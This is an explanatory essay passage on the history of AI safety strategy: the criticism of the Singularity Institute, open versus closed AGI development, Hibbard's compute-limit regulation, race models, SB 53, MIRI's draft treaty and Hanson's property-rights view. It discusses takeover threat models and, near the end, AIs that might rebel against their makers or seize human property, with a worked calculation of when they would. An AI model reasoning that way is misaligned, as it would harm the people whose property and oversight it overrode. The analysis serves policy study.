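Some donors asked GiveWell, which evaluates charities, whether the Institute was a good use of their money. GiveWell (2010) accepted that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, but did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky interviewed the Institute's staff in February 2011. One project they described was a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet and nutrition, which had no obvious connection with superintelligence (Karnofsky 2011).

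In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long criticism on LessWrong, much of it about the Institute as an organisation. He thought its staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or Friendly AI theory, such as blog posts and rationality training. To him, they seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but they had few impressive achievements to support that belief. He wanted them to test themselves, for example by producing something that strangers would pay for. He had also seen no on-record statements from Thiel or Kurzweil, the Institute's best-known supporters, endorsing its specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed with those views.

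He was also troubled by the theft of $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for the year. An intern who later became chief operating officer uncovered the theft.

Karnofsky also doubted the basic plan. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if someone switched on an AI that had been proved Friendly, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He preferred "tool" AI, which would work out the best action and show it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, instead of carrying it out. He thought the Institute was encouraging people to build something more dangerous than ordinary software, and that withholding donations would probably do more for its mission than giving.

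The Institute took the organisational criticisms well. Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong but not yet answered clearly in writing. In a longer reply, he explained that a research team needed at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of outstanding mathematicians, so the Institute had first built a community that could provide both. He admitted that its leaders had often overestimated their rationality.

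The Institute sold the Summit in December 2012 and left rationality training to a separate organisation. It renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013, and announced in April that it would concentrate on mathematical research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and that Karnofsky then led, gave the Institute $500,000.

On tool AI, Muehlhauser replied that even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent. This has held up well, as companies that began by selling chatbots that only answered questions soon turned them into agents that browse the web and run programs, because customers find these more useful. Karnofsky answered a similar argument by saying that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness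 either. If so, finding a way to restrain such people was more important than developing the theory.

His complaint about testing was harder to address. A theorem about ideal reasoners can be correct but irrelevant to the machines people build, and the Institute might not discover this for years. In December 2020, the Institute announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

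Karnofsky's own tests could also miss the influence that an organisation with weak finances and few publications might have on AI developers. In correspondence that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Institute, quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI. Looks had told a conference that AI developers really should listen to Yudkowsky, "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". But a conference remark is weak evidence of influence, and donors have no good way to measure it.

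### The case for building in public

The Singularity Institute supported one open project, OpenCog, an open-source attempt at general AI. Goertzel launched it in 2008, a year after he became the Institute's director of research. The Institute gave a grant, and Goertzel's company Novamente contributed a large body of code. Google funded eleven student interns to work on OpenCog that summer. The Institute's interest later faded, and Goertzel stepped down as director in 2010.

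Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave two main reasons for preferring open development, though they called their preference intuitive. They distrusted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints". They also expected more people to find more mistakes. Programmers call the idea that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" Linus's law, after the creator of Linux.

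They added that secrecy might not keep the technology safe anyway. A member of a closed group could defect, an outside power could seize the work by force, or someone could take over the group's leadership. The group's confidence that none of this would happen should count for very little.

Goertzel and Pitt conceded that terrorists could copy an open project and turn it into something terribly destructive. It reassured them somewhat that terrorists have made little use of the dangerous knowledge already in textbooks, apparently because people who join such groups are seldom good at turning research into working systems. But Goertzel and Pitt did not claim to know how long this would last. An AI that could do the engineering itself would remove much of this protection.

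Another difficulty is that OpenCog's developers could not make others follow the fourth of Goertzel and Pitt's nine methods, which is to make sure that an AI's first rounds of self-improvement happen slowly, with people closely involved. They could do this with their own copy, but anyone who downloads open-source code is free to remove whatever slows the AI down. Goertzel and Pitt wanted to develop advanced AI soon, before better technology let less scrupulous people get there by brute force, but that would at most give the careful developers a head start.

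In *Open Source AI* (2008), Hibbard argued that the public had a right to see the design of a superintelligence. He compared its designers to company managers and elected governments, who are supposed to act for owners and citizens but may serve themselves instead. The best protection, he argued, is to let people see what they are doing. He thought the designers of a superintelligence would be acting for all humanity, "whether they like it or not", and would face far more temptation than any politician. Even if Yudkowsky could prove an AI safe, Hibbard argued, outsiders should check the proof, since mathematicians often find errors in one another's work only after publication.

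Hibbard was puzzled that the Singularity Institute's leader expressed contempt for politics but wanted every AI to meet strict conditions. He asked how anyone could enforce those conditions without governments, and whether the Institute meant to create an AI that would take control of the world before governments could react. He had reason to ask, since Yudkowsky had said in 2000 that success meant creating at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe.

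Hibbard answered the objection that open code would help malicious or incompetent builders by saying that better people should build faster and then use their AIs to stop the others. He expected democratic governments to have years to respond, and to win because they had more resources than anyone else. His prediction is plausible if the outcome depends on money and computers. But his answer gives up much of the appeal of openness, because the winner would decide who may use a design that everyone can read.

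In 1989 Bill Hibbard released Vis5D, a program for viewing scientific data in three dimensions, as open source. He reported that none of his fears about doing so came true and that its users were constantly generous. His experience shows that open projects can be pleasant and productive, but not that open AI projects would be safe, since a bad copy of Vis5D could not have destroyed anything.

### How openness affects a race

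If twenty people study a design and each has a 5% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one notices it is about 64%. If twenty teams can build the machine and each has a 5% chance of skipping the precautions, there is the same chance that at least one will skip them. But a reviewer's discovery helps only if every team fixes the flaw, whereas one careless team may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

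In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom pointed out that a developer can be open about some things, such as its safety methods and goals, but not others, such as its code. If everyone has the same code and methods, developers differ mainly in their computers and data, so more of them end up close to the leader.

A close race makes two kinds of safety measure harder to use. One is a pause. Bostrom imagined a control method that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is working. A developer with a three-month lead cannot use it without falling behind. The other is any precaution that makes the AI less effective. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer with a big lead can use it and stay ahead.

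Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will control superintelligence and keep the benefits for itself, as Hibbard and Goertzel feared. Bostrom thought this might be an important advantage, depending on whose wishes would otherwise prevail. But he was sceptical that many AIs would keep one another in check. They might all share the same flaw if their developers had used the same code, and competition among Homo sapiens did little to protect the other human species that once lived alongside them.

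He concluded that publishing safety methods and goals was probably good, while publishing code and scientific results might be harmful in the long run. He favoured letting outsiders help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans. This seems the most sensible compromise, since it would give Hibbard much of the transparency he wanted without giving every reader a working machine. It may be hard to arrange, because reviewers often need the details of a system to tell whether it is safe.

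In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) reported disagreement both inside and outside the field of AI safety. She thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create general AI and choose its values.

### The laboratories that followed

Companies, not Yudkowsky's private team or Goertzel's volunteers, built the leading AI systems. But several of the people who started or funded those companies had belonged to the same circles as Yudkowsky and Goertzel.

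Shane Legg worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, and in 2006 he argued with Yudkowsky online about whether anyone could prove that an AI was friendly. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that year's Singularity Summit and used the trip to approach Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Tallinn invested as well. Google bought the company in 2014.

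Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015, also helped fund the Future of Humanity Institute, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. His reason for starting OpenAI was closer to Hibbard's view than to Bostrom's. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI". OpenAI later became much less open. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it did not disclose the model's size or training method, citing both competition and safety.

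The link with Anthropic dates from May 2011, when Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute on a phone call. Timelines records that Dario Amodei was also on the call. In 2021 Amodei co-founded Anthropic with other former OpenAI staff, and Tallinn led its first large funding round. Karnofsky joined the company in 2025. The call shows how few people were discussing the subject seriously at the time, though it is not evidence that the Institute changed anybody's mind.

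Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went much further in 2023. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funded and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This probably overstates his influence, since the success of deep learning after 2012 would have attracted money and talent anyway. Still, people who had set out to make superintelligence safe seem to have hastened the founding of the companies now trying to build it.

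In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted engineers to be able to walk out so that a board could not interfere with them. Events at OpenAI tested this idea in November 2023, when its non-profit board dismissed Altman. The board existed partly to put humanity's interests ahead of the company's. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which defeated the board, and Altman was back within five days.

Yudkowsky regards the result as a disaster. In 2021 he wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, because it replaced an early spirit of cooperation with a contest over who would own the technology. He no longer thinks any team, including his own, should try to build a superintelligence now, and he wants governments to stop everyone from trying.

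Goertzel objects mainly to who is in charge of AI development. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to develop AI on a network that no single company owns, and in his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares he still favoured open, decentralised development. Bostrom's analysis points to a difficulty with this approach. None of the volunteers who share code can afford to build a data centre, and the strongest open models now come from large companies that decide for themselves what to release.

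## Government regulation and treaties

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, expected rich companies and governments to own the most powerful AIs. He thought individual researchers would make the breakthroughs, but that wealthy organisations would then read their papers, hire them or buy their work. A government might also seize the research and forbid the researchers to publish it, as he said had happened with cryptography in the 1970s. He expected the most powerful AIs to run on computers costing $5 billion rather than $5,000, and thought the ones to fear were those that could form close personal relationships with huge numbers of people.

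Hibbard thought that the owners of superintelligent machines would choose what the machines valued. A company would want profit, a government would want political or military power, and the researchers they employed would have little say. He thought that only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make such organisations build AIs that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules like those on cars, household chemicals and pollution.

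He was right about ownership, since a few very rich companies now build the leading systems. The next step in his argument is less secure, because he counted governments among the organisations with selfish motives, so the regulator might want a dangerous AI as much as the companies did. He relied on pressure from voters as the safeguard, which works only if voters know what their government is building.

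### Why Yudkowsky expected regulation to fail

Yudkowsky had already rejected regulation in *Creating Friendly AI*, where he predicted that Congress would enforce whatever sounded most plausible. Every proposal he had heard for compulsory design features involved something "unbreakable", such as a version of Asimov's laws. He thought these rules treated an AI as an enemy to restrain and did nothing to give it good goals. Regulators might even see an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole and forbid it.

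Yudkowsky also did not believe that anyone could write a law that a court could verify and that would guarantee a Friendly AI. One guideline for nanotechnology recommended encrypting the blueprint inside a self-copying machine so that any copying error would turn it into nonsense, and an inspector could check that fairly easily. But he thought a law requiring Friendly AI would be more like one requiring programmers to write well-organised code. It could force someone who didn't understand the idea to write code that looked well organised, but it couldn't ensure that the code really was.

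It seems too much to ask that regulation guarantee safety. Building codes stop some bad builders even though they don't guarantee that a house will stand. Yudkowsky granted that a review board would help if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, but he worried about the chaos it would cause by imposing its ideas on the others. If one careless project can cause a catastrophe, improving the worst project may be worth a lot of inconvenience to the rest, but not if the board makes them all adopt an unsafe design.

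He trusted the brightest researchers rather than a board. He expected them to end up in the most advanced projects and thought they were the most likely to handle the problem well. If governments outlawed AI research, he expected fringe groups or rogue states that cared less about safety to take the lead.

In his reply to Hibbard on 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky disagreed about what the danger was. He wrote that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the problem was people doing it by accident. A company that tried to build a superintelligence devoted to its profits would not end up ruling everyone, he argued, because the machine would not do what the company thought it had asked for. People who fought over an AI's values were "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He thought anyone who did know how to give a machine values could easily choose ones that represented humanity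 fairly. He found it hard to believe that such a person would do anything "so small and mean" as seek profit or power, so his argument left voters nothing to decide.

The last belief fits badly with his own view of machines. He had stopped expecting intelligence to bring good goals, and technical skill doesn't guarantee good motives in people either. Accidents may be the main danger until someone can control an AI's goals, after which conflicts of interest become dangerous.

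Hibbard answered the next day that AIs built for profit could enrich their owners at everyone else's expense, and that AIs built for military victory could kill a lot of people. He still thought so nine years later, in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). He worried more about a machine that knew its rich owners' values accurately and dominated everyone else on their behalf than about one that failed to learn human values. Muehlhauser was not sure whether the technical or the political problem was harder. He compared getting the first superintelligence to learn and pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

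In 2003 Yudkowsky agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, because with enough computing power, people who did not understand intelligence might still produce it by brute force. He did not propose a policy based on this, but limiting computing power would make such an accident less likely even if no official could judge a machine's goals.

### A rule in enough detail to enforce

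On 26 May, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name "one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity. He said that no supporter of AI regulation had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard replied three days later. He said he had no practical experience of politics, law or security, and that professionals would need to refine his ideas. His draft covered any artefact that learns and can perform at least N mathematical operations a second. It required such a machine to have his happiness reward as its only initial goal, and experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness.

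He guessed that N should be about 10^15. He wanted a number low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a person, but high enough to exclude ordinary applications. The rule would not cover most weather models anyway, because they do not learn. The owner of a harmless learning program that needed more speed could apply for an exemption, and inspectors would check how the owner used the program. Courts would settle disputes with the help of expert witnesses.

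Hibbard described a strict and a less strict way to enforce the rule. Under the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could develop learning machines above the limit. The government project could include people from private companies and pursue several competing designs, and its huge resources would draw talented designers away from illegal projects. The less strict version would also allow licensed private projects with inspectors on their design teams, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that they complied. In both versions, the National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

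To find illegal projects, he proposed watching both computers and people. Few factories make chips, so a government could require them to build a control into every chip faster than a cut-off of N/1,000 or N/10,000, which is 10^12 or 10^11 operations a second. The control would detect large groups of chips working closely together and shut them down unless they had an inspection certificate. A government could also let only inspected server centres buy chips above the cut-off. Police would recruit informers, because an ambitious project involves many people, some of whom will take bribes or inform on one another after a quarrel.

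Hibbard proposed treaties that would ban military use of learning machines above a set limit and create bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He thought enforcement would have to last only until the Singularity, when safe AIs would take over the task.

Hibbard also listed ways the plan might fail. Quantum computing might let anyone with $100 million build machines that perform 10^30 operations a second, or a project might reach human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations a second. Saddam Hussein might spend large sums on a million PlayStation 2 consoles and some brilliant designers. Sony rated the console's processor at about 6 billion operations a second, so a million consoles together would exceed Hibbard's limit about sixfold, but each would be far too slow to need a control.

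Yudkowsky answered that the draft law was an example of what he feared, because it would have required Hibbard's happiness reward, which he considered "invariably fatal". He thought Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He added that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's design. Hibbard replied that prohibiting reinforcement learning would ensure safety only by eliminating intelligence.

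Yudkowsky was right to object to the required goal. By 2004 Hibbard had replaced his fixed happiness recogniser with one that kept learning, so within about a year the law would have required a design he had already improved on. Requiring a goal also spreads any mistake in it to every large AI. But these objections do not apply to the limit on computing power, the chip controls or the inspectors, which could all work without a required goal.

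### The objections Hibbard expected

Hibbard had answered nine objections shortly before he drafted the rule. One was that government employees are too stupid to understand AI designs. He replied that the government had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project. He also argued that designers would have to show that their designs were safe, so regulators would not have to work them out unaided. If some clever designers refused to cooperate, he expected others just as clever to take part.

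Another objection was that nobody can know what an AI is thinking. Hibbard agreed that people could not trace its detailed thoughts, but said they could predict that it would try to satisfy its values, so inspectors should check those values. This would be good advice if designers wrote the values into the machine. Today's developers can show an inspector the rewards they used in training, but the trained network consists of billions of numbers, with no readable list of its values.

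Regulators might also limit the intelligence of AIs to what they themselves could understand. Hibbard's solution was to let safe AIs design more intelligent ones and verify one another's designs. The safety of later AIs would then depend on the first one, which people would have to judge without help from other AIs.

Some critics wanted an AI to care about all beings, not only humans. Hibbard answered that a machine could not learn from a goal stated in words until it understood the words, and that it would need some other goal to learn them. He also feared that an AI that cared about all beings might destroy humanity for being violent and xenophobic.

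He had more trouble with countries that chose not to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that non-democracies would keep disappearing and that the democracies, being richer, would create a safe Singularity first. The American federal budget was then about $2.3 trillion, and he could imagine a safe-AI project on that scale. Relying on the democracies to get there first now looks like a poor plan, because Chinese companies are only months behind the leading American ones.

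In 2003, Hibbard thought regulating AI would be counterproductive while nobody was close to real machine intelligence. He expected that once machines started to surprise people, frightened voters would no more tolerate unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power. But he wanted the debate to begin early. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the Singularity Institute's first Summit had no speaker in favour of regulation, and suggested James Hughes, who ran the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, as one. Hughes agreed that people had paid the subject too little attention, and thought moderate rules would help prevent demands for a complete ban.

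### What the limit would cover today

Hibbard thought machine intelligence would first appear in a facility like the one that housed Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world. Hibbard gave its speed as 4 × 10^13 operations a second, so his limit was 25 times higher. Today a single chip can exceed it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* gives Nvidia's ratings for its Rubin chip, which depend on how many bits the chip uses to store each number:

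| Type of arithmetic | Operations a second | Compared with Hibbard's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, for training | 3.5 × 10^16 | 35 times |
| 8-bit, for training | 1.75 × 10^16 | 17.5 times |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 | 4 times |
| 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 | 13% |
| 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 | 3% |

Hibbard's draft does not specify which type of arithmetic counts toward its limit. In 64-bit arithmetic, the usual standard for supercomputers in 2003, one Rubin chip nearly matches the Earth Simulator and is well within the limit. But developers mostly train AI with 16 bits or fewer, and at that precision the chip far exceeds it. By that measure, a hospital with one modern server would need an exemption for a program that learns to read X-rays.

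His cut-off for individual chips would cause even more trouble. He thought 10^12 operations a second would be plenty for graphics and sound, but a home computer with a good graphics card is now about a hundred times faster than that.

What a model can do depends a great deal on the total computing used to train it, and California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, regulates models on that basis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A computer running at Hibbard's limit of 10^15 operations per second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Finishing in 100 days would require about 12,000 times that speed. In theory, 660 Rubin chips could supply this using 8-bit arithmetic, though real training runs fall well short of the chips' rated speed.

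Someone with a slow computer can train for years without exceeding a speed limit, and someone who has finished training under a limit on total operations can then run thousands of copies of the model. Limiting speed seems better if the worry is a hard takeoff, because a seed AI with little computing power has less scope to test and run improved versions of itself. A limit on total operations is better for deciding which developers to watch, because it does not affect the hospital.

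SB 53 also requires much less than Hibbard demanded. The largest developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million, must publish their safety frameworks. According to an analysis by a California Assembly committee, developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the law protects whistleblowers. Legislators dropped a provision that would have required independent audits from 2030, and the law does not require a licence to train a model.

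### Races between countries

A national law cannot stop a race between countries. Vinge imagined such a race in 1998, between two countries with military programmes to build a superintelligence, each convinced that the first to succeed would win permanently. They would spy on each other with better and better technology and take very large risks in the final hours. He thought that a hard takeoff during an arms race might cause human extinction.

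Opponents of AI regulation sometimes pointed to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute asked whether arms control could work for AI, and in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) he set out to identify how controlling AI differed from controlling nuclear weapons. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) then argued that countries had more to gain from controlling AI, but would find it harder.

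The gains would be larger partly because a small lead could matter more. A country whose drones are slightly worse than its rival's can still deter that rival with old nuclear weapons. But a few months' lead in an intelligence explosion might put one country many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm a nuclear rival safely.

Shulman and Armstrong also thought developing AI would be more dangerous than developing nuclear weapons, because an accident was a much more serious possibility. The Manhattan Project's scientists had considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, and calculated that this was extremely improbable. With AI, everyone would share the risk of an accident, while the winner of the race would get most of the benefit, so the most optimistic or reckless country would tend to take the lead.

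A treaty restricting AI research would be harder to enforce than one restricting nuclear weapons, which require rare materials and large, specialised equipment. AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors might have to monitor scientists and machines throughout every participating country. Punishment could also come too late, because a country that cheated successfully might be strong enough to ignore sanctions. The growth of data centres has since made the computers easier to find, though researchers' discoveries are no easier to detect.

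Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the conflict between speed and safety into a mathematical model. They made these assumptions:

- Several teams, n in all, race to build the first AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.
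- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team makes the best choice it can, given what the others choose. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, every team sets its safety at µ/(en), or at 1 if that is more than 1. Safety therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or the enmity between them (e) rises. A high µ increases safety, because a team then gains little from cutting corners compared with differences in ability.

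Using their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more can increase the danger, though this seems odd. Suppose e = 1 and two teams both know that one of them is 0.3 ahead. The leader can cut its safety to 0.3. To catch up, the other team would have to cut its own to zero, which guarantees a disaster, so it doesn't try. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If neither team knows who is ahead, each has to weigh a slightly better chance of winning against a definite loss of safety, and with these numbers both choose complete safety.

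Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability, because only the weaker teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With µ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. If enmity and µ are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

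Armstrong and colleagues recommended merging teams and reducing enmity, for example through joint projects and shared discoveries. In their model, when five teams know nothing about any team's capability and µ = 2, reducing enmity (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk of disaster from 60% to 20%. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e, and real teams can change their plans.

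The result on information complicates arms control, because inspectors who report each country's progress also show its rivals how close the race is. A treaty that only made progress visible could therefore encourage countries to rush. The treaty would also have to limit what countries do with the knowledge, for example by capping the size of their training runs.

### Yudkowsky's support for a ban

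In 2001 Yudkowsky thought a worldwide cap on computing power was impossible. When Bill Joy wrote that "we" should give up dangerous technologies, Yudkowsky objected that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He argued that anyone who claimed they could turn the whole world away from computing should first prove it by getting the world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. Without worldwide compliance, he expected computers to keep improving until AI could be built by countries that defied the cap, then by small groups, and finally by "a lone hacker in a basement". He also thought delay would increase the danger, since more computing power makes AI easier to build but does not obviously make it easier to build safely.

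By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted governments to attempt a worldwide ban on large AI training runs. In a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for them to shut down all such runs and all large AI computing clusters, and to track sales of the chips. He also wanted them to limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and to make international agreements so that the work did not move elsewhere. He might have allowed AIs trained only to solve problems in biology, but would have dropped that exception if it complicated matters.

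He wanted the limit to fall over time, which partly answers his own earlier objection. A fixed limit would gradually stop working as algorithms improved. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every year, in five years a run of 10^24 operations will achieve what takes 3.2 × 10^25 today.

Yudkowsky wants a ban because he thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence using anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone will die. He and Nate Soares make this argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In 2001 he thought the leading projects were the most able to make an AI safe, but he now thinks none of them can. This also removes his strongest argument against regulation, which was that officials could not recognise a safe design. If there are no safe designs, they do not have to identify one, and counting chips is much easier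 than judging a machine's goals.

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which would postpone superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, potentially for decades. The book's website has its own version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which the authors offer only as an illustration because they are not policymakers or experts in international law.

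According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement would begin with the United States and China. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip is roughly at Hibbard's limit. The treaty would also limit total training, and the two limits work together. This table shows how long it would take to reach each total at full speed:

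| Rule | Total operations | One H100 | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI: training needs approval and monitoring | 10^22 | 116 days | 7 days |
| MIRI: ban on further training of an existing model | 10^23 | 3.2 years | 72 days |
| MIRI: ban on all training | 10^24 | 32 years | 2 years |
| SB 53: legal duties begin | 10^26 | 3,200 years | 200 years |

Someone with the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore break the treaty's total ban, but only by running the cluster for about two years without anyone noticing. The ban is strict by current standards. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was the first model to use more than 10^25 operations, over ten times the permitted amount.

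Much of MIRI's plan resembles Hibbard's draft. It relies on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips, and it includes inspectors, protection for informers and an international body modeled partly on the IAEA. It leaves out the goal Hibbard required and his government project to build a safe AI.

The treaty would also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips. This is probably necessary, because banning large training runs does little good once small ones are enough to build the same systems. But such research is hard to monitor, as Shulman and Armstrong pointed out, since a researcher can have an idea without using a monitored data centre. The draft relies on national agencies, whistleblowers and intelligence services to find forbidden research.

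Enforcement between the two main powers is another weak point. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would make decisions unanimously, including whether to approve short-notice inspections, so each country could apparently block a ruling against itself. The draft lets members respond to credible evidence of a superintelligence project with sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes. Those measures might stop a small country, but using them in a dispute between nuclear powers would be dangerous.

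MIRI suggests that governments start with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, followed by secure communication channels, advance notice of large training runs and tests of inspection methods. It does not expect them to adopt all its proposals at once, but argues that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion creates it. However, in a 2012 exchange with Hibbard, Muehlhauser had warned that if governments came to treat superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, they might race to build it instead of banning it. Hibbard said in that exchange that slowing AI was impossible and that people should work on making it safe and fair. By 2023 Yudkowsky was asking for far stricter government control than Hibbard ever had.

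### The American position in 2026

The American government has chosen a much lighter approach. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licences. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

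The framework is closer to Yudkowsky's 2001 preference for informal pressure over formal requirements than to anything he or Hibbard proposed later.

California's SB 53 is binding, but the administration has tried to override state laws of this kind. Koonin mentions a December 2025 executive order with that aim and a March 2026 proposal urging Congress to set a uniform national standard. Hibbard had expected frightened voters to insist on regulation once machines began to surprise them. SB 53 is a small step in that direction, but unlike Hibbard's draft, neither it nor the federal framework sets a limit above which a developer needs permission.

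## Markets, property and ordinary law

Hanson thinks people can get through the transition to superintelligence mostly with institutions they already have, such as property, contracts, insurance and courts. He does not want a special project to build the first superintelligence, or a regulator to choose its goals. His case depends on many AIs having similar power, since they would then need ways to trade and settle disputes.

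### Why Hanson prefers law to values

In *Friendly Projects vs. Products*, a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson distinguished the worry that the winners of a race to build AI might treat the losers badly from the worry that the AI might turn on its makers.

To protect the losers, he suggested that rivals buy shares in one another. If two AI companies own 30% of each other and one earns $1 trillion, the other receives $300 billion even if its own project fails. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers trying to profit from the First World War. If one country threatens another, the banker behind the threatened country can fight or buy control of the attacker.

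Hanson thought developers had fairly strong reasons not to build an AI that would rebel. He accepted that they might not bear the full cost of a very destructive AI, which could justify some wider regulation. He mainly feared that they would overestimate their control, and suggested that prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, might reveal this error. Yudkowsky answered that rebellion was his main concern, and that testing an AI would not show how it would behave in new circumstances.

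Hanson expected many comparable AIs because, as he argued the next day in *Shared AI Wins*, developers would share standards and improvements.

He thought that such AIs could cooperate without caring about one another. Family feeling and loyalty to a small group do little to sustain a world economy. In his view, strangers cooperate for reasons that are not limited to humans: they dislike risk, fighting destroys what they are fighting over, and courts and other institutions enforce deals that benefit both sides.

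Hanson (2009), in *Prefer Law to Values*, argued that people should want robots that are capable and obey the law. When he asked his law and economics students what sort of robots they would want, most chose weak, stupid ones that were easy to kill. He compared this to choosing a new country because its people were short and sickly. A sensible emigrant, he thought, would look for a place that valued her skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, and would care much less about how its people answered surveys about their values.

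Once robots were vastly more capable, people would have few skills to offer them. Hanson compared people in that position to retirees choosing a country to live in, who most need the locals to respect their property. He thought people could have a long and prosperous future if robots used the same law with people as they used among themselves.

### A retired shareholder

Suppose a retired nurse owns $300,000 of shares in a fund that invests in every listed company. AIs do all the paid work, run the companies and own many of the other shares. If output doubles every year for ten years, it grows about a thousandfold, and if her shares grow at the same rate, they will be worth about $300 million. Even if her share of the economy falls by nine tenths, she will have about $30 million. She can live very well on a tiny part of such an economy, as long as the AIs honour her claim.

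For that to happen, the fund must keep her name on its register, the companies must pay her dividends, and the courts must act against anyone who withholds them. On Hanson's argument, the AIs have a reason to support this, because the same rules protect their own shares. An AI that helps remove the human shareholders may wonder whether a stronger group will later remove older or slower AIs like itself.

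The risk of later losing everything gives AIs a reason not to seize people's property, but the strength of that reason depends on how much people own. Suppose people own 1% of everything, and the AIs could seize it and divide it in proportion to their own holdings. Each AI would become about 1% richer. An AI that cared only about its expected wealth would refuse to join in if the seizure added more than a 1% chance of later losing everything. If people owned 60%, each AI would become two and a half times as rich, and the added chance would have to be above 60% to deter it.

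The nurse is therefore safer once people own only a small part of the economy. She is in most danger if AIs become strong enough to take property while people still own most of it, and a fast takeoff makes this more likely.

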